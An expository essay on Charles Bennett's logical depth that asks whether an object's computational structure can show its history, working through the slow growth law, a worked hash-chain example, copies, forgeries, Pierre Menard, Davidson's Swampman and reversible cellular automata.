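# Copies, Forgeries and Logical Depth: What an Object's Structure Can and Cannot Say About Its History

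## What is logical depth, and why is it read as a sign of history?

Logical depth is a measure of complexity from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies digital objects through the programs that generate them. Roughly, an object's depth is the time a computer needs to produce it from its shortest description. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM Research, devised the measure in the 1970s. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin trace its first appearance in print, in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (2023), to a 1977 paper by Gregory Chaitin, one of the field's founders, who thanked Bennett for permission to present it. Bennett published his own full account, "Logical Depth and Physical Complexity", in 1988.

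Bennett defined logical depth to quantify an impression most people have about certain objects. A random sequence, a row of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas all seem trivial, but he wrote in 1988 that the human body and the digits of pi "contain internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history" (quoted in Vereshchagin and Shen, *Algorithmic statistics*, 2016). Someone who has only a deep object, and no record of its origin, can infer that a good deal of work probably went into it. The inference can fail because depth depends only on the object's bits, so two identical objects have the same depth even if one took a million years to form and the other took a second.

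### Programs as explanations

Any digital object, such as a genome or a photograph, can be written as a string of bits x. A program that prints x and then halts is somewhat like a theory from which x follows. Bennett makes this comparison in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), treating the various programs for x as rival explanations of it. He reasons that a universal computer (one that can run any program) can carry out every formal deduction and, he presumes, simulate every physical process.

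Infinitely many programs output any given string x, and Bennett uses Occam's razor to choose among them. The shortest is called the minimal program of x, and its length in bits is the information content, or Kolmogorov complexity, of x, written K(x). A string of a million zeros has a tiny minimal program, a loop that prints "0" a million times. The minimal program for a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than a "print program", which contains the record verbatim and an instruction to print it.

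A minimal program is itself incompressible, to within a constant number of bits. If a much shorter program could generate it, that program plus a brief instruction to run the result would be an even shorter program for x. A program that is not minimal may be compressible. If a 1,000-bit program for x is itself the output of a 900-bit program, 100 of its bits are redundant. Explaining x by the 1,000-bit program therefore assumes 100 bits of coincidence that a better explanation would not need. Bennett calls these "ad-hoc assumptions".

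There is also a way to take all the programs for x into account at once. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, a chapter from 1994, imagines a monkey at a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1, typing a program at random. The algorithmic probability of x is the chance that the computer, running whatever the monkey typed, outputs exactly x and halts:

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that output x,

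where |p| is the length of p in bits. Each program has to mark its own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. A particular 10-bit program has one chance in 1,024 of coming out of the monkey's typing, and every further bit halves the chance, so short programs supply most of P(x). Leonid Levin proved that −log2 P(x) equals K(x) up to a constant. A string with a short description is therefore also a string that the monkey is comparatively likely to produce.

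### From running time to depth

Nothing so far has involved computing time. Andrei Kolmogorov noted this gap in 1965, when he remarked that some objects might have very short programs that take unrealistically long to produce them. He planned to study the matter elsewhere but, according to Semenov and colleagues, published nothing more on time-bounded complexity. They also recount an example that Leonard Adleman gave in 1979. The number 2^136 + 1 has a short description and is easy to write out from it. Its largest prime factor has a description almost as short ("the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1"), but finding it requires factoring. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a similar example, the endgame table, which lists the outcome of best play from every late position of a game such as chess. The rules fit in a short program, but producing the table from them takes a great deal of computation.

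Bennett tried out several definitions in 1988 before he settled on one, and the discarded ones help to explain the final form.

Defining the depth of x as the running time of its minimal program makes depth unstable. Suppose the minimal program runs for a trillion steps and is three bits shorter than the print program, which finishes almost at once. A small change to x, or a switch to a different computer, could make the print program shorter, and the depth of x would drop from a trillion steps to very few. A three-bit difference is also weak evidence, because a coincidence of that size occurs one time in eight.

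A natural repair is to admit every program up to s bits longer than the minimal one and take the fastest. This is stable enough, but Bennett objected that it deals badly with ties. If 2^k different programs, each n + k bits long, all output x, then together they are as likely to come out of the monkey's typing as a single n-bit program, and they ought to count for as much. A randomised search gives the idea. If most sequences of coin tosses lead quickly to the same answer, then each program that contains one such sequence is long, but the answer is still easy to reach quickly. (Bennett said in 1994 that it was possible, though unproven, that there are objects with a high probability of arising fast but no single program that is both small and fast.)

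So his final definition leaves the excess length of a program alone and limits how far the program can itself be compressed:

D_s(x) = the smallest T(p) among programs p that output x and satisfy |p| − K(p) < s.

T(p) is the running time of p in steps, and |p| − K(p) is the number of bits by which p is compressible. The significance level s sets how much unexplained coincidence a faster explanation may contain. If x has a depth of a trillion steps at significance level 50, every program that outputs x in less than a trillion steps is compressible by at least 50 bits. Some authors also allow programs compressible by exactly s bits, which doesn't change the idea.

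In the 1994 chapter Bennett gave a version in terms of probability instead. Let P_t(x) be the part of the algorithmic probability of x that comes from programs halting within t steps. Then x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b).

When the monkey produces x, it has almost always typed a program that runs for more than t steps. With b = 20, the exceptions make up less than one in a million of these cases.

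The compressibility and probability versions of logical depth nearly agree. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) shows that an object with a depth of d steps at significance level b in the compressibility version has the same depth in the probability version, at a significance level that differs from b by at most about K(b) bits. K(b) is the information content of the number b and grows roughly as log b. The paper's bounds in the other direction are looser.

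The connection between depth and the past is easiest to see in the probability version of the definition. Bennett treats it as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that x originated in a process of fewer than t steps. If x is t-deep with b bits of confidence, he rejects the hypothesis as less likely than tossing b tails in a row with a fair coin. The test assumes that the set of all computations that produce x is, in his phrase, "a fairly-weighted microcosm" of all the causal processes by which x could have arisen, which the mathematics does not establish. If the real world favours some histories far more than choosing programs at random would, 2^(−b) is the wrong probability. This is the most important assumption in reading depth as history, and it concerns the plausible history of x, the origin that the most economical explanation assigns to it. The calculation does not use the actual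 history, the events that produced this particular x.

### What is shallow, and what might be deep

A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses are at opposite ends of the scale of information content, but both are shallow, so neither is evidence against a quick origin. The string of zeros has a high algorithmic probability, and a good share of it comes from small, fast loops. A coin-toss string of N bits has a very low algorithmic probability, about 2^(−N), but a significant part of it comes from the print program, which is also fast. Antunes and colleagues show that, at a significance level of order log N, random strings of length N have a depth of order N log N steps, which is about the time it takes to copy the string out.

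Bennett's candidate for a deeper object is the second million digits of pi. The digits look random, so someone who didn't recognise them would use a program that prints them directly. A small program can also produce them by computing pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next million. This is slower than copying them, and nobody knows a program that is both small and fast. The depth of pi remains a conjecture because nobody has proved that no such program exists.

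Even if the conjecture is right, there is a limit to how deep the digits of pi can be. Bennett calls an infinite sequence strongly deep if the depth of its opening segments eventually outgrows every computable function of their length. Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, restate Bennett's result that no computable sequence is strongly deep. This rules out the digits of pi, which a computer can generate to any length. Bennett's example of a strongly deep sequence is the one that records whether each computer program eventually halts, which no computer can generate.

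Some finite strings are provably deep. For a large N, one can be found by simulating all computations that run for fewer than 2^N steps and printing the first N-bit string, in alphabetical order, whose probability of arising from those computations is below 2^(−N/2). Such a string must exist because the probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(N/2) of the 2^N strings can reach that threshold. The procedure is short to describe (about log N bits to specify N, plus a constant c for the instructions), so the string's total algorithmic probability is high, but almost none of it comes from fast programs. The string is therefore 2^N steps deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. Bennett adds that the procedure takes time doubly exponential in N, which rules it out for any physical computer.

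### The slow growth law

A measure of organisation should not rise sharply for trivial reasons. Bennett considered but rejected a measure based on shared information, the number of bits saved by describing two parts of an object together instead of separately. Smashing a pane of glass instantly creates countless fracture surfaces, each matching another down to the atoms, so the fragments share an enormous amount of information even though nothing interesting has happened.

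The slow growth law guarantees that depth does not behave like this. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints the 1988 paper's abstract, which states the law informally. A deterministic process cannot quickly produce a deep object from a shallow one, and a probabilistic process is unlikely to do so, but a slow process can.

For the exact version, give the computer a string x together with a program q that the monkey has typed, and suppose that q turns x into y in T(q, x) steps. Choose two significance levels, s1 and a larger s2. Then the probability that

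D_s2(y) > D_s1(x) + T(q, x) + c

is less than 2^(−(s2 − s1) + c′), where c and c′ are constants that depend only on the computer. So y can be deeper than x by roughly the time spent on turning one into the other. Anything beyond that takes luck, and each extra bit of difference between s1 and s2 halves the bound on the luck. A gap of 30 bits brings it to about one in a billion, times a constant.

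The proof is short enough to sketch.

- Let p be the fastest program for x that is compressible by fewer than s1 bits. By definition it runs for D_s1(x) steps.
- Join p and q into one program, which makes x and then turns it into y. It takes D_s1(x) + T(q, x) steps plus a small constant.
- Suppose y is deeper than that at level s2. Then the joined program is too fast, and by the definition of depth it must be compressible by at least s2 bits.
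- Fewer than s1 of those bits can come from redundancy inside p. The other s2 − s1 or more must come from q, either from redundancy within it or from a coincidence between q and p. But the monkey typed q at random, and the chance that a random program is compressible by k bits, even with p to hand, is only about 2^(−k).

A deterministic process corresponds to a fixed q. If q is k bits long, the monkey types it with probability 2^(−k), so the bound rules out an exception once s2 − s1 exceeds k by more than a constant. To get around the law, q must be long and already contain something deep.

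Bennett's physical illustration is a flask of sterile nutrient, which soon becomes a thriving culture if seeded with one bacterium but not otherwise, even though the second law of thermodynamics would permit the change without the seed. Bennett attributes this to a "putative" slow growth law for physical systems. "Putative" is apt because the theorem is about computations, and it applies to flasks only to the extent that a computer can simulate them without a large loss of speed.

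Bienvenu and Porter later gave a more direct proof of the slow growth law for infinite sequences. This version says that if a computation that finishes on every input turns Y into X, and X is strongly deep, then Y was already strongly deep. They also proved that a computation fed an endless supply of coin tosses has probability zero of producing a strongly deep sequence, even with no limit on its running time.

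The slow growth law makes depth usable as evidence. Someone who finds a deep object can infer that a slow process made it, that something already deep went into its making, or that something very improbable happened. We can't tell from the law which of these occurred, and depth commonly comes from elsewhere, as it does with a bacterium in a flask.

### Computing it

No algorithm computes depth, because Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem). A string that looks like coin tosses might be the output of a tiny program that halts after a very long time, and no general method can rule this out.

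One can prove that an object is deep by running every program up to the time limit and showing that the ones that output the object are compressible, though Bennett estimated that this takes exponential effort. There is no way to prove that a shallow object is shallow. Objects that people have not fully understood therefore tend to look more random and less deep than they are. Bennett regarded this as normal in science, where there are always some phenomena that need a better explanation.

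He also thought that uncomputability matters little when we know the cause and want to know how deep its effects will typically be. If a computer can simulate a physical system in t steps, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the system has produced anything much deeper than t. Showing that a system does produce depth is harder, because it means ruling out every shortcut. In general, that runs into open problems in the theory of computation. For example, no one has ruled out that a faster method could always predict the outcome of a very long computation carried out in a small memory.

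Depth also varies with the choice of computer, and by more than information content does. Changing the computer alters K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, but it can change running times by a polynomial. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t^2 + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. He said that for a string's depth to be reasonably robust, the string should be longer than the few thousand bits that such imitation programs take up. Depth can therefore separate a thousand steps from a trillion, but it is no use for fine comparisons.

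Depth also depends on the significance level. Antunes and colleagues construct an infinite series of strings, each one bit longer than the last, and a matching series of significance levels at which the depth grows faster than any computable function. Raising each level by a single bit admits a much faster program, so the depth drops sharply and its growth becomes computable. A figure for depth therefore means little without its significance level, and a figure that holds only at one exact level is weak evidence.

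### Depth as the value of a message

In 1988, Bennett also proposed depth "as a formal measure of value", meaning the value of a message to the person who receives it.

Bennett locates a message's value in its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have worked out unaided, but only with considerable effort. Information content does not measure this value. A record of coin tosses has as much information as a string of its length can have, but hardly anyone would want it. Bennett contrasts it with an ephemeris, a table that gives the positions of the moon and the planets for every day of a hundred years. Vereshchagin and Shen reproduce this example. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the initial conditions used to calculate it, but people want it because it saves them the calculation. Obvious repetition has no such value, since the receiver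 could have filled it in at a glance.

This seems right as an account of why people buy tables, and it fits the definition closely. The equations and initial conditions correspond to the short program, the table is its output, and the depth is the amount of calculation in between. It is less convincing as an account of value in general, though some later writers have built ethical systems on depth. The alphabetically first string that no fast computation is likely to produce is very deep, but it saves its owner a calculation that nobody had any reason to do. Depth measures how much work a message saves the receiver, not whether that work was worth doing. The amount saved also depends on what the receiver already has, so Bennett also defined relative depth, the depth of one object when another is given as input.

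Bennett's proposal is also openly loose in another way. He defines the value of a message as "the amount of mathematical or other work plausibly done by its originator", which may differ from the work actually done. A navigator who buys an ephemeris can check its figures against the sky and estimate how much calculation such a table would ordinarily take, but cannot tell from the figures alone how the seller got them.

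## Why do a copy, a re-creation and a lucky accident score the same as the original?

The definition of depth implies that measuring an ephemeris's depth would not help the navigator find out how the seller got the figures in it.

The definition of logical depth uses only a string, the programs that print it, a standard computer and a significance level. If two objects a and b are the same string of bits, every program that prints a also prints b in the same number of steps. They therefore have the same depth at every significance level, regardless of how each was made.

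The argument is almost trivial, but it applies to anything calculated from the bits alone, including information content and algorithmic probability. No formula of this kind could separate an original from its duplicate. Telling them apart requires information from outside the object, such as a second object (as in relative depth) or an outside record.

Whether a copy of a physical object scores the same as the original can depend on how finely we describe them. A painting and a good copy may match in a photograph but differ under a microscope. The finer descriptions are then different strings and may have different depths. Accurate copies of a computer file can't differ in this way, because they match in every bit and a file has no content finer than its bits.

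All duplicates of an object have the same depth, but how misleading that depth is depends on how each duplicate came about.

### A chain of a thousand blocks

An artificial example lets us count the work exactly. A hash function turns any string of bits into a short, random-looking string, and changing one bit of the input produces an unrelated output. Take a chain of 1,000 blocks, each 640 bits long. Every block contains the hash of the previous block, some fixed filler and a number. The number must be the lowest one that makes the block's own hash begin with 20 zeros. Assume that the hash function behaves like a random function with no shortcut, so that the only way to find the number is to try 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Nobody has proved this for any hash function in use.)

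The blockchain behind Bitcoin works on a similar principle. *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye's proposal for an ethics based on logical depth, gives it as a practical example of a very deep record.

A random hash begins with 20 zeros about once in 2^20 (roughly a million) tries, so finding all 1,000 numbers by search takes about 1.05 billion hashes. The search program is short because it needs only the rules and the filler, and it prints all 640,000 bits of the chain.

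The depth of the chain is lower than 1.05 billion hashes, because the significance level allows a program to contain some of the answers. Let s be 2,000 bits. Writing out one of the numbers takes about 20 bits, so a program could print 100 of them outright and search for the other 900, which takes about 944 million hashes. Spreading the 2,000 bits over the whole chain saves more hashes. Two bits can record a number's remainder when divided by 4, so a program that contains all 1,000 remainders needs to test only every fourth candidate and finishes after about 262 million hashes. A counting argument shows that, for a typical chain, no other use of 2,000 bits does noticeably better, so this is the depth at this significance level.

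Each additional 1,000 bits of s halves the depth. Once s is a little over 20,000 bits, a program can contain all the numbers and only has to compute the 1,000 or so hashes that link the blocks.

Suppose four people each hand over this chain, identical to the last bit. The first made the original by searching. The second copied it. The third repeated the whole search by the same rules without having seen the original, and the fourth guessed all the numbers.

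| How the chain came about | Hashes its maker computed | Was there a long search in its past? | Depth at s = 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original search | 1.05 billion | Yes | 262 million |
| Copy | None | Yes, by someone else | 262 million |
| Independent re-creation | 1.05 billion | Yes | 262 million |
| Lucky accident | About 1,000 | No | 262 million |

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have happened if the original had been different. If the original had contained a wrong number in block 7, the copy would contain the same wrong number. The person who repeated the search would still have found the right one, and the guesser's coins would have landed as they did. Nobody can recover these facts about causes from one finished chain.

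### Copies

The copyist reads 640,000 bits and writes them out again, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. Someone could correctly infer from the chain's depth that a long computation occurred in the copy's causal past, but would be wrong to infer that the copyist did it.

None of this breaks the slow growth law, because the copyist started with a deep object.

Bennett knew that depth spreads by copying. He wrote in 1994 that the bacterium that seeds his flask of nutrient seems only slightly less complex than the bottle of descendants it quickly produces. In the same talk he showed a beer-can pull-tab he had found on the ground outside the conference hotel. It was trivial and worthless, but so unlikely to exist except as a by-product of biological evolution that it had probably made the ground under it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. A factory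 presumably stamped out the tab in an instant, along with many others. Its depth is therefore good evidence that a civilisation existed, but hardly any evidence of how long the tab itself took to make.

Bennett also described two copies of a newspaper in dispensers in the same city. They match because both came from one earlier source, along what he called a "V-shaped path in spacetime". A reader of either copy can infer that somebody did the work of writing the paper, at the bottom of the V. But the reader can't tell from the text how many rounds of copying came between the writing and that copy, or how many other copies there are.

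A copy can even be split into two parts that are not deep. Bennett gives a construction for this, applied here to the chain x. Tossing a coin 640,000 times gives a random string r. Comparing r with x bit by bit, and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, gives a second string y. On its own, y is as random as r, because the tosses in r scramble every bit of x, so both strings are almost certainly shallow. Anyone who has both can recover the chain immediately by comparing them in the same way. The pair is therefore deep, but examining r or y alone would not show that a billion hashes had gone into the chain.

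Carrara and Soavi (2010), in *Copies, Replicas, and Counterfeits of Artworks and Artefacts*, point out that a forgery may be a copy of a painting, but the painting is never a copy of the forgery. A test that only checks whether two things match can't show which was copied from which. Angius and Primiero, in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, define exact copies of programs by a relation called bisimulation, which holds when each program can match the other's behaviour step for step. The relation is symmetric, so it can't settle which program came first. It can also hold between two programs written independently. Bisimulation is therefore a sensible test of whether one program can replace another, but it doesn't establish whether either was copied.

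### Forgeries that are not duplicates

Depth may still be of some use against forgery, because most forgeries are not exact duplicates. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined a forgery in 1968 as an object "falsely purporting to have the history of production requisite for" an original work. Carrara and Soavi, who quote the definition, note that a forgery in this sense need not be a copy of anything. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, for example, did not reproduce any painting by Vermeer.

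They also retell a thought experiment by the philosopher Michael Wreen about a world that has sculptors but no painters. An artist called Ginus announces that he will unveil a new art form, painting, the next day. Kidnappers seize him before he can paint anything, and another artist, Linus, makes the first painting and attributes it to Ginus. The only painting in the world is then a forgery, even though no original exists for it to copy.

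A fake in another artist's style is a new object with its own content, so it has its own depth, which may be higher or lower than that of a genuine work. Van Meegeren, for example, composed his pictures himself and lied about who had composed them and when. The argument from identical content doesn't apply, since the fake and the genuine works are different strings in any reasonable description. Depth still might not expose the fake, because a forger could make something as deep as a Vermeer.

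The hash chain shows how much this distinction can matter. Suppose a forger alters the filler in block 500 and wants to pass the result off as a valid chain. The alteration changes the block's hash, so the number in block 500 almost certainly no longer works. A new number changes the hash that block 501 has to contain, and so on to the end. The forger has to search again for 501 numbers, which takes about 525 million hashes. Vidal and Delahaye say that the depth of the blockchain makes such currencies "nearly unfalsifiable in practice", and that seems fair for this sort of alteration, but making an exact copy of the chain still takes almost no computation.

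Some false histories concern who owned or used an object, not how it was made. Carrara and Soavi give the example of Alexander the Great's armour, which is authentic if Alexander owned or used it. An identical suit from the same workshop that he never owned or used would have the same kind of origin but would not be his armour. They therefore define a counterfeit as something intentionally produced to convince someone that it has a historical property it lacks. Because this definition requires an intention to deceive, a critic who honestly attributes a Giotto fresco to Cimabue is mistaken but has not produced a counterfeit.

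Goodman thought exact duplicates were a problem only in some arts. He called painting "autographic", meaning that even the most exact duplicate of a Rembrandt is not genuine. Music is "allographic" in his terms, because its notation determines which work a score is of, so an accurate copy of a Haydn score is as genuine as Haydn's manuscript. Depth is a property of strings, which are about as allographic as anything can be, so comparing paintings by depth requires first turning them into something like scores.

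### Independent re-creations

The person who repeats the search for the hash chain does all the work the original maker did. In this case depth is a fair guide to the work that went into the object, including the part its own maker did. It doesn't show that someone had already done the same work elsewhere. The two searchers computed about 2.1 billion hashes between them, but the two chains together are barely deeper than one, because a program can search once and print the result twice.

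Borges (1939), in *Pierre Menard*, invented a writer who sets out to re-create *Don Quixote* without transcribing it. According to the study guide *Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote*, he plans to arrive, through his own experiences, at the conditions in which he would write exactly the same story. The narrator finds the two texts "verbally identical" but considers Menard's almost infinitely richer.

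As strings, Menard's passages and the matching ones by Cervantes have the same depth, however much or little work either man did. Franson's *Pierre Menard* (2008) quotes the narrator's account of Menard's endless drafts and thousands of ripped-up pages. The narrator likes to think that faint traces of the earlier drafts show through the final version, but concedes that only a second Menard, reversing the work of the first, could recover them. If the words are exactly those of Cervantes, however, the text contains no such traces.

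Whether Menard re-created the book is open to dispute. *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?* sets out Wreen's case that he was a kind of copyist. Menard had read Cervantes's novel before he began, and he explicitly intended to match its text in every detail. His defenders can reply that he never transcribed anything, and that trying to produce a matching text is different from transcribing one.

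I think information content favours Wreen on one point. The rules of the hash chain determine every bit of it, so two people who follow them will produce the same chain without any contact. A novel is full of choices that could have gone otherwise, such as the name of a horse or the order of two adjectives. Bennett uses the phrase "frozen accidents" for similarly arbitrary evolutionary choices in genomes. Someone who had never come across *Don Quixote* would have to match all of Cervantes's arbitrary choices by luck, and each bit of arbitrariness would halve the chance. Menard doesn't need that luck because he has read the book, so much of the information in his text came from Cervantes, even if the labour was his own.

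So pure re-creation is realistic mainly for objects that a short set of rules nearly determines, such as the digits of pi, a table of primes or this hash chain. A second text identical to a long novel is either a copy in some sense or an extraordinary accident.

### Lucky accidents

Suppose someone builds the hash chain by tossing coins for the number in each block. A guess is right about once in a million tries, so the chance of getting all 1,000 numbers right is about 2^(−20,000), or one in a number with some 6,000 digits. If everything else in the blocks also came from coin tosses, the chance would fall to 2^(−640,000). A guesser who succeeds needs only about 1,000 hashes, to link each block to the next. The resulting chain is as deep as one produced by a long computation, even though no such computation occurred anywhere.

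The exponent of 20,000 is about the same as the significance level at which the chain's depth drops sharply. The two match because a fast program for the chain has to contain about 20,000 bits that could be derived from a better explanation, and a fast random process has to get about as many bits right by luck.

The lucky guesser has a counterpart in philosophy. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001) reprints a 1986 lecture in which Davidson imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices anything wrong. Davidson argued that the replica could not recognise his friends, since it had never met them, and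 could not mean anything by its words. He added in a footnote that it would only need time to acquire the right sort of causal history.

At the moment of the lightning strike, Swampman and Davidson have the same physical structure, so any description of one's structure fits the other's. Their depth is therefore equal, even though Davidson is the product of a long evolution and education and Swampman was produced by a thunderstorm. This conclusion does not depend on Davidson's view of meaning.

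The philosopher Ruth Millikan had come up with a similar double in 1984. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (2014) says that Davidson was mainly concerned with the double's missing personal past, whereas she was concerned with its missing evolutionary past. In her view, Swampman is not human, because a species is held together by its history. He also has no parents, birthday or native language.

But Millikan accepts that we could learn a lot about Davidson by examining Swampman. We could infer that Davidson is tall, that he speaks French with an accent and that he can be persuaded to play the piano. These inferences work because the two have the same inner constitution. Depth is also a feature of that constitution, so we could infer Davidson's depth from Swampman's, but we could not infer Davidson's birthday.

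Millikan also asks, partly as comic relief, whether Swampman is possible at all. Biologists object that large organic molecules don't form when someone throws the right components together at the right angles. The components won't stick, and cells have to build such molecules through long chains of reactions in the right order. The hash chain is different because a random process can produce any finite string with some probability, however small, while whether a fast route to a human body exists depends on chemistry.

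Millikan then considers a way of making Swampman that physics seems to allow. If a body can decompose into a swamp, then reversing the motion of every particle would make the swamp assemble into the body. But she suggests that the resulting Swampman would run backwards, with his blood returning nutrients to his digestive system and light streaming out of his eyes. The slow growth law, if it holds for physical systems, raises another problem, because a swamp that quickly and reliably turns into a deep object must already be deep. It may look like any other swamp, but its depth would lie in the exact positions and motions of its particles. That arrangement would itself have to come from something deep or from an earlier lucky accident.

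### Does depth make a fast origin improbable?

A defender of depth could reply that this is too pessimistic. They could argue that although depth can't prove that an object has a long history, by Bennett's statistical test it makes a short one very unlikely, and we rarely get more than that from any evidence.

This is a good answer to the lucky accident. Even 10^50 guesses for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would have a negligible chance of producing the hash chain, so we can ignore the possibility that the chain on someone's disk is a lucky guess.

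Seeing the chain is strong evidence against a lucky guess, but it doesn't help us tell a search from a copy. Suppose we know that a person set out to obtain this chain by searching, copying or guessing, and that a search or a copy would have been free of errors. Searching or copying was certain to produce exactly these bits, while guessing had a chance of about 2^(−20,000). By Bayes' rule, seeing the chain multiplies the odds of searching against guessing by about 2^20,000, but leaves the odds of searching against copying unchanged. If 999 out of every 1,000 such chains are downloads, the chance that a given owner did the search is one in 1,000, and the chain's depth is no reason to revise it.

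Algorithmic probability assumes a computer that starts with nothing except the program the monkey has typed. A program that reads an existing object and repeats it is short and fast, but a blank computer has no object to read. To print the chain quickly, a program has to contain the answers, and the chance of the monkey typing those is tiny. Bennett's calculation therefore puts a quick copy in the same class as a lucky guess, even though copying happens all the time in the actual world and such lucky guesses never happen.

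Copying is especially common among the things that people find deep. Millikan writes that a "massive replicating process" keeps a species going, as new genes are copied from old ones. She also describes a person tomorrow as a sort of copy of the same person today. Bennett estimates that parts of a higher organism share at least a hundred million bits, if only because each cell carries the same genome. He calls such shared information an almost unavoidable side effect of reproduction. The safest guess about the immediate origin of a deep object in nature is that most of it was copied from something else.

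Assuming a blank start is more reasonable if the question is about the whole past of the object's content. If we follow a chain of copies back far enough, we reach something that was not a copy, and either slow work or great luck must have produced it. Depth is evidence for slow work at that point if we assume that the world began in a fairly simple state and that random programs are a fair sample of the processes in it. This fits Bennett's description of depth as the "plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history". He also wrote that, because there are many ways to compute any output, "we can make no absolutely certain assertions" about its origin from the object alone.

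Giving the computer existing objects to copy from would make copying as easy in the calculation as it is in life, but each object's depth would then depend on which objects the computer had been given. Albrecht, a member of Bennett's audience, raised a similar case when he asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that there is no problem if the operating system counts as part of the program, because its length then counts too. If it counts as part of the computer, then the computer has the whole genome built in and "could not fairly be called a simple computer". On such a machine a program of a few bits would print the genome at once, so the genome would be shallow. Our hash chain would also be shallow on a computer that came with the chain in its memory.

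## Can an object with a long history be shallow?

A copy of the hash chain appears to have taken more work than the copier did. An object can also appear to have taken less work than it did, because a process that runs for a billion years or a trillion computing steps can produce something no deeper than a sequence of coin tosses.

At a significance level of 2,000 bits, even the original chain's depth is only about a quarter of the work put into it. A clumsier maker who tested every candidate a thousand times would have computed about a trillion hashes and ended up with the same chain. Depth counts the steps required by an economical explanation of the object, so wasted steps don't add to it.

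Bennett's statistical test has the same limit. It lets us reject the hypothesis that an object originated quickly if the object is deep, but failing to reject that hypothesis for a shallow object gives us no reason to believe it.

### The old rock

In 1994, Bennett used old rocks as his example of objects whose depth may be less than their age. A rock typically contains physical evidence of the time since it solidified, such as its isotope ratios. But he would not call the rock deep if a computer could reproduce its ageing quickly.

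A computer can calculate a rock's isotope ratios without simulating its history year by year. Half of a radioactive isotope decays in a fixed time h, so the fraction left after t years is 2^(−t/h). A program that contains the starting composition, h and t can evaluate this formula almost as fast for a billion years as for a day. Chance determines which atoms have decayed, and even a year-by-year simulation would not predict them. The program has to list them, just as a print program lists coin tosses, and this adds to the rock's information content but hardly to its depth.

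A geologist can work out the rock's age from its isotopes, and the program contains that age as the number t. The rock's plausible history therefore spans many years but takes few steps, and Bennett calls it "rather uneventful". The same rock would have a high thermodynamic depth, a measure that depends on the process as well as the final state.

We can't always tell whether a long time was uneventful in this sense. Bennett left the question open for Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries. Today's spot may contain evidence of the particular history that led to it, or it may not differ systematically from the spot of a hundred years ago. If it doesn't differ, the last century did not make it logically deeper.

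Much has happened on the sun that a short formula would not reproduce, but most of the evidence is gone. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett notes that the sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but that its hot, turbulent motion probably erases details such as the positions of old sunspots fairly quickly.

### Lost evidence

In the discussion printed with Bennett's 1994 chapter, Albrecht asked what happens to the complexity of a flask of bacteria after they die. Bennett answered that the flask is probably still pretty deep immediately afterwards, but becomes "shallow again" once the bacteria have decayed to an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on. This is consistent with the slow growth law, which limits only how quickly depth can rise.

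A toy system helps show how a long history can stop contributing to an object's depth. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, uses a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes in steps according to a fixed rule. A cell's next colour is the opposite of its colour one step ago if exactly two of its four nearest neighbours are black now, and the same as that earlier colour otherwise. Bennett starts the automaton with a repeating pattern with one small irregularity, and a complicated wake spreads out from it. For a long time the row gets deeper, because the best way to explain it is to retrace the run from the simple start.

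If the automaton runs long enough, however, a typical row is random and shallow. This is puzzling at first because the rule is reversible. Any two successive rows determine all the earlier ones, so the system never loses information about its past.

Bennett explains that a program that retraces the history has to contain the exact number of steps, t, which takes about log2 t bits to specify. Suppose the automaton's state takes 1,000 bits to write out, and the rule and starting pattern take 200 bits. Ignoring small overheads, the program lengths compare as follows.

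| Typical number of steps, t | Bits to name t | Program that retraces the history | Program that prints the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About a million | 20 | 220 bits | 1,000 bits |
| About 2^400 | 400 | 600 bits | 1,000 bits |
| About 2^800 | 800 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| About 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 bits | 1,000 bits |

After a million steps, a program that prints the state directly needs 780 more bits than one that retraces the history, so the true history is a much better explanation. After about 2^800 steps, the number of steps, t, takes about as many bits to name as the state does. The print program is then just as short and finishes almost at once, so the state is shallow. Bennett applies this argument to runs comparable in length to the recurrence time, which is how long a closed system takes to return close to its starting state and is exponential in the system's size.

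This applies only to a typical number of steps. If someone stops the automaton after exactly 2^900 steps, the program can specify that number in a few bits, whereas most numbers of that size have no such short description. Retracing the history is then still the shorter explanation, and the state may be extremely deep if there is no shortcut for computing it.

Running the automaton backwards to recover its past would eventually produce the simple pattern, but the pattern would also appear from any other state on the same cycle. If that cycle includes a good share of all the possible states, reaching the simple pattern is no evidence that the system began there.

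Bennett extends the idea to the Earth. If someone sealed the planet in a large reflective box and let it come to equilibrium, its state would no longer be complex. Nobody could infer from the box's contents that they had once included life, cities and libraries.

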